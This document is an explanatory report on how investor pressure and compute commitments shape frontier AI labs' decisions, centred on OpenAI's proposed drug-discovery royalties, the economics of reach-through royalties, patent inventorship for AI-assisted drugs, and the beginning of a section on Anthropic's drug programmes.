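# Commercial pressure on frontier AI labs: investors, drug discovery, medical products and control over release decisions

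## Why frontier AI labs need large revenues soon

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Training and running these models takes a lot of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and have signed contracts to pay for capacity years ahead, in sums far above their current revenue. Investors have covered the difference so far, and they expect a return.

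The labs therefore have a strong reason to find new things to sell, and they are looking in medicine, among other fields. Their reliance on funders also raises the question of how much those funders influence what a lab sells, who may buy it, and when it releases a new model.

### What the labs sell and what they spend

OpenAI began with subscriptions for individuals. It has since added workplace subscriptions, usage-based fees for developers who build the models into their own software, and a free tier that earns money from advertising and shopping, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026). Anthropic depends far more on business customers. About 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's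 on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of those customers can cut their use, or leave, with little or no notice.

Labs use compute to answer customers' requests and to train and test their next models, and the second use costs more. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for that half-year and its computing and infrastructure costs for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure may include more than compute, because quarterly totals from the research firm Sacra imply only about $8.9 billion for all of Anthropic's compute in the same months. By either estimate, serving customers took roughly a quarter of the money or less. A lab that stopped developing new models could look much more profitable until a competitor's better model took its customers.

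OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimates that close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

### Paying for capacity before it exists

The company that builds a data centre usually borrows the money for the land, grid connection, building and chips, and lenders want to see a tenant first. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's capacity is on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay. So a lab that wants capacity in 2029 has to sign in 2026 or 2027, when it can only guess at its sales in 2029.

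OpenAI has signed many such compute commitments. In November 2026 it contracted for 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026), a small commitment compared with its largest ones. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total counts every contract at face value and includes optional maximums, so OpenAI may never pay all of it.

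The company's plans have grown too. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026) reports that a July presentation has $856 billion for compute and infrastructure over the same period, but warns that the two figures may not cover the same things (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July plan assumes that revenue will rise nearly tenfold, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even with that growth, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in.

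It is hard for outsiders to judge how binding these contracts are because, as AIStockWire points out, most of OpenAI's contract value has no public cancellation terms. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as demand appears, and keeps its contracts flexible, which may well be right. Anthropic had to disclose more when it sold shares to the public. It has roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, about half due before the end of 2030, and it told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

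### OpenAI's compute and revenue series

In January 2026, Friar published three years of figures to support the claim that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The last column shows revenue divided by compute.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
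| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion or more |

The revenue column shows run-rate revenue, which takes a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this is well above what it earned. OpenAI's run-rate revenue for 2025 was over $20 billion, but its revenue that year was $13 billion. OpenAI's figure also includes a forecast, because it adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

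OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The run-rate reached about $50 billion at the end of September. Two months later it was about the same, some 20% below the company's plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. When missed targets came up earlier, in the spring, Friar answered that a young business is "not perfectly forecastable" on every measure (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products*, 2026).

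Friar explains the series as a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models make better products, more people pay for them, and the revenue buys more compute. This is a reasonable description of how the company hopes to grow, but the table cannot show that compute drives revenue, because in this cycle revenue also pays for compute. If OpenAI simply bought compute in proportion to the sales it expected, the table would look the same even if the extra chips had added nothing to sales. A popular model could also produce the pattern by attracting customers as well as investors whose money pays for chips. There are also only three data points, for two quantities that were both tripling every year, and much else in the AI industry grew quickly in those years and would fit about as well.

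The events of 2026 suggest other causes as well. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, credited OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Customers' cool reception of GPT-6.2 was at least part of the reason for the flat autumn. The ratio of revenue to compute spending also varies. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in a single quarter, partly because the company had to buy expensive short-term capacity.

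Friar's claim is still partly right. A lab that has run out of chips cannot serve more customers, however many are waiting, and Friar believes that more compute in those years would have brought faster growth. Good evidence would be a data centre that opened late for an unrelated reason, such as a delayed grid connection, followed by a matching shortfall in sales. Without such evidence, compute seems to be a requirement for revenue rather than a cause of it. This matters to investors because the commitments would carry little risk if more chips reliably led to more sales. Instead, the bills are largely fixed while income depends on whether customers like the next model, which puts pressure on decisions about products and releases.

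### How suppliers become shareholders

Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a deal with Nvidia for computing capacity. At the valuation OpenAI gave, Amazon's investment bought about 6% of the company. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI had leased the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. Phillips (2026) writes in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that Anthropic similarly covered much of its computing cost by selling stakes in itself to suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet.

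A chipmaker can buy shares in a lab, the lab spends the cash on that company's chips, and the chipmaker books the spending as revenue. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) calls this "circular financing". The supplier can also invest less than it planned, as Nvidia did when its letter of intent for $100 billion became a $30 billion investment.

A chip or cloud supplier that owns shares in an AI lab benefits from the lab's growth through both what it sells to the lab and the value of its stake. It might therefore press the lab harder for revenue than an ordinary investor would. It could equally be more patient about profit, because it collects its fees whether or not the lab is profitable. Either way, it has little reason to favor a decision that leaves rented capacity idle.

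### Four routes from investors to decisions

Investors can influence a lab most directly by attaching conditions to new money. A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep returning to investors, who can refuse, offer a lower price, or pay in instalments that depend on some event. Late in 2026, OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it was asking for. Conditions are usually written into a contract, so this kind of influence is the easiest to prove if the contract becomes public.

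Votes and board seats give investors more formal power, but a large investment does not always bring them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors.

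Investors can put pressure on a listed company without giving orders, because they can sell its shares if they dislike a decision. A falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff. Anthropic has faced this pressure since it listed in November 2026, and in early December its shares stood 45% above their initial offering price. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, but investors already react to its results by trading shares in other companies. On the day OpenAI's flat revenue was reported, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though Nvidia also faced a damaging Senate hearing.

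Staff are investors as well, because the labs pay them partly in shares. An engineer or a manager whose savings depend on the company's valuation has a personal reason to want a launch to go ahead, even without pressure from outside shareholders. This is the hardest of the four routes to document, because no contract records the motive and the same people may sincerely believe that the launch is a good idea. Staff shares can also carry formal power. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

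### What directors of a public benefit corporation may and must weigh

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Directors of an ordinary American company owe their duty to the shareholders, though courts give them wide freedom in how they pursue it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

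Delaware law, under which both companies are incorporated, does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest in this balance. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the matter, and avoid a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. They may therefore hold back a profitable model because they think it is dangerous, or release it if they considered the danger and judged the benefits greater. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over a failure to balance. A patient or user harmed by a product cannot sue on this ground, though other legal remedies may exist. This corporate form therefore does more to protect directors who want to resist investors than to compel reluctant directors to do so.

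### Why medicine pays slowly

Friar named health and science among OpenAI's priorities for 2026, and suggested that in fields such as drug discovery the company might one day share in the value its models help create. Drugs take a long time to earn money. Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They improve the molecule and then test it in cells and animals, which is called the preclinical stage. If the results are good enough, the drug's developer asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to begin trials in humans.

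Human trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the FDA then reviews the evidence. Getting from a target to US approval takes about 10 to 15 years. About 90% of the drugs that get as far as human trials fail, most often because they do not help patients enough or because they do harm.

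A model that finds good molecules faster shortens the early years of drug development but not the trials, and it lowers the failure rate only if the molecules are also better. At the usual pace, a target that researchers pick in 2026 would lead to an approved drug between 2036 and 2041, long after the labs must pay for much of their compute. Income from new drugs can hardly cover those bills. Subscriptions that drug companies buy today can help, and so can the prospect of drug income, if it persuades investors to value the labs more highly now.

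### How to tell whether investors mattered

A decision that makes money for investors is not, for that reason alone, a decision that investors caused. The same questions help to separate the two in any particular case:

- What exactly did the lab decide, and when?
- Who gained from it, and did anyone lose?
- What record links the decision to investors? A contract term, a regulatory filing or sworn testimony counts for much more than a suggestive date.
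- Which other explanations fit? A lab may hurry because a rival is about to launch, restrict a product because it is short of chips, or hold a model back because its staff judge it unsafe or a regulator requires it.
- Who had the power to stop the decision, and did they know about it in time?

The fourth question will often be the hardest to settle, because the explanations overlap. In 2026, for example, OpenAI cut prices in response to competition from Anthropic, and the cuts also increased sales while OpenAI was raising money. Without a record of what its managers discussed, an outsider cannot tell which consideration mattered more to them, or whether they distinguished between the two.

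## OpenAI's proposal to share in drug revenues, and who owns AI-assisted patents

In early 2026, OpenAI's executives began talking about taking a share of what customers earn from discoveries made with the company's models. OpenAI calls this value sharing, and drug discovery was the usual example. The company has announced no such deal since. It charges drug companies based on how much they use its models, and the history and arithmetic of drug royalties largely explain why.

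### From Friar's post to Altman's offer

In a post on 18 January 2026, Friar wrote that in fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". For drugs, IP (intellectual property) mostly means patents. Friar said on a podcast that if a drug company used OpenAI's technology to help develop a breakthrough medicine, OpenAI could take a licensed portion of the drug's sales, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's CFO laid out new revenue sources to fund all that compute*. OpenAI would then make money when its customers did, Friar argued. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", The Information reported.

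These are different arrangements. A licence to a drug normally lets its holder make or sell the drug, and a drug company would be very unlikely to grant one for its most valuable product. A portion of sales is a royalty, which leaves the drug company in control. An outcome-based price could be a single fee, due when a drug enters trials or wins approval. Friar probably meant a royalty, since the podcast example was about sales and The Information interpreted the Davos remark as a profit-sharing stake.

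Some reports interpreted the plan as covering discoveries by individual users. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI researcher, replied on X that Friar had meant licensing or IP-based partnerships that large organisations had shown interest in. Any such deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and "not something that would impact individual users", he wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He added that OpenAI was not doing this yet.

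Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a more concrete arrangement at a conference in San Francisco on 3 February. He said OpenAI could cover a drug company's costs for using its models and "get some royalty" from what the company discovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had no such partnerships. Friar's examples had left open whether the customer would pay for its usage as well, in which case the royalty would be an added charge rather than a way to finance the company's research.

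It is unclear how much investors influenced the idea. Friar's post presents revenue as the source of money for more compute, and City AM's *OpenAI's real IP play* attributed the talk of IP to OpenAI's need to make a lot of money fast. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment later in February, so its executives had good reason to describe future income attractively. But finance chiefs often do that, and no public contract, filing or testimony shows an investor asking for drug royalties.

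### What OpenAI sells to drug companies instead

OpenAI works with several large drug companies. Eli Lilly began a collaboration in 2024 to find medicines against drug-resistant bacteria, and Novo Nordisk signed a partnership in April 2026 to analyse data and identify drug candidates, according to Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI has not announced a share of drug sales in either deal. Large customers negotiate their own agreements, so a private clause could grant one, but everything OpenAI has published suggests that these are ordinary sales of its products.

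The main product is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026, with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its first customers (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The models help scientists review literature, analyse genetic data, compare possible drug targets and plan experiments. OpenAI also offers Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace that doesn't require access to the models. Only organisations that pass OpenAI's review can use the models, and only for internal work, not in products for outside customers, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

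During the preview, using Rosalind did not draw on customers' existing credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI ended the preview in September and began charging published prices on 5 October. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. The prices below come from two OpenAI lists. *Flagship models* covers customers who connect the models to their own software through an API, and *ChatGPT Rate Card* covers large organisations that use Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for running AI agents.

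| Model and route | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (general model), API | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, API | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, Work and Codex (promotional, until at least 31 December 2026) | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind, Work and Codex | $5 | $25 |

OpenAI charges drug researchers 50% more for a specialised model than for GPT-6 Astra, at least through the API. It collects that money immediately, whether or not the research succeeds, and neither price list includes a royalty.

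OpenAI could more easily demand a royalty if Rosalind did something that no other model could. Rosalind has outperformed OpenAI's general models, but unevenly. In June 2026 an updated Rosalind scored 27.5% on a test of medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). In genomics it needed 31% fewer tokens. It had a more impressive result in a launch test, for which Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and asked the model to predict what they would do. The best of ten attempts beat more than 95% of the human experts' earlier scores. Even so, a company that disliked a royalty on Rosalind could use a general model for much of the work.

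In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose software agents monitor studies, track development timelines and look for likely delays. OpenAI is adding the team and its technology to Rosalind and did not disclose the price (Mills 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). The purchase extends OpenAI's work from the search for molecules to the long administrative work that follows. OpenAI said it wants to help scientists both make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments. Project management tools are easier to sell as software than in return for a share of a drug's revenue, because customers can see within months whether their projects run on time.

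### Reach-through royalties and why drug companies resist them

OpenAI's idea has a long history in biotechnology, where it is called a reach-through royalty. The maker of a research tool receives a payment based on sales of products found with that tool. The tool might be a genetically altered mouse, a method for screening chemicals or, now, an AI model, and the drug need not contain any part of it.

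A reach-through agreement can help a researcher with little money, who gets the tool now and pays only if something comes of it. But in a 1998 article in *Science*, *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that each toolmaker with such rights adds another claim on the same future product, and with enough claims nobody may find the product worth developing. The best-known example in the debate is the OncoMouse, a mouse altered to develop cancer. DuPont controlled the patents and asked for rights in what researchers discovered with the mouse, and universities objected. In 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that discouraged reach-through claims on tools developed with its money, and in 2000 it reached an agreement that let the non-profit scientists it funded use the mice without giving DuPont those rights.

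Some toolmakers have still done well. Stanford University licensed the basic technique for splicing genes, known as the Cohen–Boyer method, to hundreds of companies and earned about $255 million, mostly from royalties on their products. The rates were low, generally 1% of sales or less. Companies used the method to manufacture their drugs as well as to find them, so the royalty was easier to justify than one for a tool used only in discovery.

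Patent law gives toolmakers little help with a drug of that second kind. Housey Pharmaceuticals held patents on a method for identifying substances that affect a chosen protein, and argued that Bayer infringed them by importing a drug it had found abroad using the method. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, rejected the argument in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) because the method had produced information about the drug rather than the drug itself. A toolmaker that wants a share of sales therefore generally needs the customer to agree to it in a contract.

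One of several reasons for drug companies to refuse is royalty stacking, in which a company owes royalties to many suppliers on a single drug. Suppose five suppliers each hold a 3% royalty on a drug that sells $1 billion a year. Together they take $150 million a year, which is half the drug's operating profit if that profit is 30% of sales before royalties. Drug companies often insist on a clause that lowers each supplier's rate when others must also be paid, but these clauses can lead to disputes. Cambridge Antibody Technology, whose methods helped to discover the arthritis drug Humira, went to court in England after Abbott tried to use such a clause to cut its royalty from about 5% of sales to about 2%. Cambridge Antibody Technology won in 2004, and the two companies later settled for a lower rate and a large cash payment.

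There are also practical objections to a royalty. It lasts for many years, makes a drug less valuable to any company that might buy it, and gives an outsider a reason to inspect research records. It may also be unclear what a general-purpose AI model contributed. A team might use one lab's model to summarise the literature and another's to design a molecule, then change the molecule by hand after a failed experiment.

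Customers can also go elsewhere. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk, already an OpenAI partner, agreed in September 2026 to use Anthropic's Claude Science. A lab that insisted on a royalty while a rival charged only for usage would probably lose the business, though that might change if all the leading labs asked for one. Hacker News' *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes* quotes a report by The Information that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, had also talked to young biotechnology companies about data licensing or partnerships. The quoted passage cites Recursion, an older AI drug-discovery company, as a precedent. Recursion negotiated large payments from drug companies for successful drugs, but few if any have succeeded.

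### Is a model more like a word processor or an investor?

The day after Altman's remarks, Albergotti (2026) compared the offer to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in return for a percentage of his next book. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti argued that AI can propose plenty of molecules, and that these do better than usual in phase 1 safety trials but are no more likely to reach approval. Albergotti concluded that trials are the bottleneck in medicine, and that a tool that helps only with discovery has not earned a share of the sales.

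Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs in 2024 and found that 80–90% had succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average, and about 40% in phase 2, close to the average. But only around ten drugs had finished phase 2, too few to show whether AI raises the approval rate.

Discovery and trials are also less separate than Albergotti suggests. Many drugs fail in trials because they act on the wrong target, which researchers choose at the beginning of discovery. A model that chose better targets would therefore make trials more successful without changing how they are run. This seems the best answer to the objection, though it relies on an ability that the models have yet to demonstrate. They are making faster progress on designing molecules for targets already chosen. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*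 laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models bound to five targets. But a protein can bind well to a target that turns out not to matter for the disease.

Altman replied, according to Albergotti, that scientific discovery with AI will be very expensive and that OpenAI might sometimes act as an investor. This changes the comparison with Stephen King's use of Word, because King can easily afford Word, while a small biotechnology company may not be able to afford months of heavy model use. Such companies already sell shares of future sales to raise cash. But most of the capital goes into trials, and free model use does not pay for hospitals, nurses or making test doses. To be much of an investor, OpenAI would have to put in money as well, and it currently spends far more than it earns.

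Chai Discovery, which started in OpenAI's offices and still has OpenAI as a shareholder, has no drugs of its own and instead sells drug companies access to its models, including versions adapted to their data. It signed six partners in nine months, including Eli Lilly, Pfizer and GSK, and investors valued it at $3.8 billion in July 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板*. GSK was sceptical and first tested the technology on targets it chose itself. Its laboratory found working binders for every one. Chai's co-founder Joshua Meier thinks AI now creates enough value to overturn the industry's long-held assumption that software earns little from drug companies and that the real money lies in owning part of a drug. If he is right, OpenAI needs royalties less than Friar's remarks implied.

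### What a 3% royalty would be worth

Suppose OpenAI holds a 3% royalty on a drug that is about to enter human trials and has a 10% chance of approval. If the drug is approved, it will launch in 8 years and sell $1 billion a year for 10 years, and OpenAI will receive $30 million a year.

Money that arrives later is worth less, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment due in one year is worth its amount divided by 1.1, a payment due in two years is worth its amount divided by 1.1 twice, and so on. The calculation has three steps:

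- Ten yearly payments of $30 million, the first a year after launch, are worth $30 million × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 at launch. That is about $184 million.
- Launch is 8 years away, so today's value is $184 million ÷ 1.1⁸, or about $86 million if success were certain.
- Only one such drug in ten succeeds, which leaves $8.6 million.

The undiscounted royalties on a successful drug add up to $300 million, about 35 times what the stake is worth today. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives an idea of which ones affect the stake's value most.

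| Change to the example | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| None | $8.6 million |
| Chance of approval rises to 20% | $17.2 million |
| Launch comes two years sooner | $10.4 million |
| Sales are $5 billion a year | $43 million |
| The deal starts five years before trials, and one project in three reaches them | $1.8 million |

A better success rate adds far more than a faster launch. The last row is the most relevant to Rosalind, which OpenAI recommends mainly for early discovery. A royalty agreed at that point is worth very little per project, so OpenAI would have to hold a great many.

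This money would arrive too late to pay for the compute OpenAI has planned up to 2030. A drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would launch at the end of 2034 and pay its first full year of royalties in 2035. OpenAI already has to invest in compute two to three years before the revenue comes in, according to StationLM's summary of an interview with Friar, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026). With royalties, that gap would be about nine years. If OpenAI also waived its usage fees, as Altman suggested, the deal would increase its need for cash in the meantime.

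Usage fees look much better for OpenAI than the royalty. A customer that paid $2.7 million at the end of each of the next four years would give OpenAI the same present value, with no risk of a failed trial. For the drug company, $1 million of free model use would be worth a royalty of about 0.35% on these assumptions. At Rosalind's API price, $1 million buys about 13 billion output tokens, so OpenAI would have to provide an enormous amount of free usage, or contribute something else, to justify a 3% royalty.

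Even a 3% royalty on every new drug approved in the US would bring in only a small fraction of the revenue OpenAI has planned for. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If each sold $1 billion a year for ten years, which is generous because most drugs sell less, OpenAI would receive $15 billion a year once ten years' worth of approvals were on the market. That is about 4% of the $350 billion in revenue that OpenAI assumed for 2030 in its July plan, and royalties would not reach that level until the 2040s.

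OpenAI could sell a royalty for cash before the drug reached the market, since specialised funds buy such rights. A buyer who shared these assumptions would pay no more than $8.6 million, but one who expected AI to raise success rates far above 10% might pay much more.

### Why a royalty holder might prefer quick trials

The wait also affects which drugs are worth backing. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this problem in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug extends life, because many of the patients die soon. A trial of a drug for treating early-stage cancer, or for preventing cancer, may have to follow people for many years.

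Budish, Roin and Williams found that private companies invested much less where trials took longer. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, which suggests that commercial incentives account for part of it. Investment was higher for cancers for which regulators accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as a change in the blood, instead of survival. Budish and colleagues estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays.

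Their explanation is partly that companies may be impatient, and partly that longer trials use up patent time. Companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, and it lasts 20 years from filing, so each extra year of trials shortens the period of protected sales by a year. In the worked example, five more years of trials would reduce the royalty's value from $8.6 million to $5.3 million if sales still lasted ten years, and to $3.3 million if the patent expired on the original date, leaving only five years of sales. US law can restore up to five years of a patent's life, which reduces the loss of protected sales but doesn't eliminate it.

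A lab with large bills due by 2030 would have even more reason than a drug company to favour quick trials. If it gave free model use in return for royalties, it would also have some say in which projects went ahead. Usage fees do not directly create a bias towards quick trials, because the lab earns the same from a token spent on preventing cancer as from one spent on treating it. However, the drug companies that choose the projects would still have the bias that Budish and colleagues found.

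### Who counts as the inventor

In the United States the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, and employees normally sign it over to their employer. If an AI model could be an inventor, its owner might try to claim the patent. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested whether it could by naming an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor in two patent applications. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The Federal Circuit did not decide whether inventions made by humans with AI's help can be patented, which is the usual case in drug discovery.

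The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed that case in February 2024. Its guidance allowed patents on AI-assisted inventions if at least one human had contributed significantly to each claim. Examiners were to judge this with a test that courts had developed for deciding which members of a human team count as joint inventors. A scientist who merely gave the model a problem and recognised a good answer would probably not qualify. A scientist who designed the request to produce a particular solution, or who substantially changed the result, might. People who had built or trained a model to solve a specific problem could also qualify, which could in principle have included a lab's own staff.

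The Patent Office replaced this guidance with a simpler approach in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the same rule to every invention. An inventor is a person who formed in their own mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention. The joint-inventor test applies only when more than one person worked together, because a tool cannot be a joint inventor.

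This is friendlier in tone to drug companies, but it leaves a hard case unresolved. A chemist might ask a model for molecules that block a certain protein, receive twenty structures, make them all and find that one works. The chemist would then have a definite idea of the molecule, but the courts would have to decide whether reading it off a screen and confirming it in a test tube counts as conceiving the invention, and the Patent Office's guidance does not bind them. Examiners usually accept the inventors named on an application, so a dispute would most likely arise years later, when a maker of generic drugs tried to invalidate the patent on a successful medicine.

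A lab seeking royalties would have a better case for a share of the sales if its model did more of the inventing. But evidence of the model's role could also help a competitor attack the patent, and without the patent the sales might collapse. The royalty would still be worth something, because the FDA gives new drugs some protection of its own, generally five years for conventional drugs and twelve for biological ones such as antibodies. Even so, drug companies have good reason to record what their scientists contributed and to avoid contracts that credit the model with the discovery.

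A lab's employees could become inventors if they worked on the molecule alongside the customer's scientists. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent may use or license it without the others' consent and without sharing the income, unless they have agreed otherwise. A drug company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials would not want to share a patent on those terms, so it would normally require the lab to sign over any patent rights before the work began.

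### Customer terms and royalties by contract

Under OpenAI's standard terms, users keep the rights in what they put in, and OpenAI assigns them "all right, title, and interest" it may have in the output, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Intellectual Property in User Content and AI Outputs*. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* explains that OpenAI may have no rights to transfer, and that the assignment settles ownership only between OpenAI and the user, without protecting the user from anyone else's claims. Anthropic's commercial terms also leave outputs with the customer.

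Owning a model's output does not automatically give a company a patent on it, because a patent requires a human inventor and an invention that is new, useful and not obvious. OpenAI's business terms also include a warning that other customers may receive similar output, according to ConductAtlas's *Provision record*. Two drug companies that ask the same model the same question might get closely related molecules, and in the United States the first to file generally has the better claim. This is a more realistic worry for a drug company than OpenAI demanding ownership.

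OpenAI could nevertheless obtain a royalty without owning any part of a patent. It would need a separate agreement in which the customer promised a percentage of a drug's sales in return for free or cheaper model use. Investors already make similar deals, known as synthetic royalties, in which they give a drug company cash for a share of its future sales. The company keeps its patents and owes the money under the contract. The Supreme Court held in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) that a patent owner cannot collect royalties for the use of a patent after it has expired, but the court left parties free to agree on payments for other things, which would include model use.

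A contract would also fit better with OpenAI's public position on patents. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, so long as others do not attack or harm the company or its users. A drug patent is valuable because it keeps competitors out, which is hard to describe as defensive. With a contractual royalty, the drug company would own and enforce the patent.

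The hardest part to draft would be the definition of a drug discovered with OpenAI's models. A broad definition might cover any project in which a scientist had asked Rosalind even one question, and careful customers would reject it. A narrow one would give customers a reason to finish the work on another lab's model to avoid the royalty. The parties could avoid most of this by naming a single research programme before it starts and fixing the royalty on anything it produces, which is close to the bespoke agreement Weil described.

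## Anthropic's drug programmes and its pharmaceutical customers

While OpenAI talked about taking a share of its customers' drugs, Anthropic began developing its own. In 2026 it bought two biotechnology companies and set up a laboratory, and the chief executive of Novartis joined its board. None of its drugs has reached human trials. For now it makes money in this field by selling software, often to companies it might one day compete with.

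### From software to drug candidates

Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* set out the original plan in October 2025. Scientists had mostly used Claude for individual tasks, such as summarising papers or writing code to analyse data. Anthropic wanted Claude to support the whole process, from early discovery to the sale of a product, and eventually to make discoveries autonomously.

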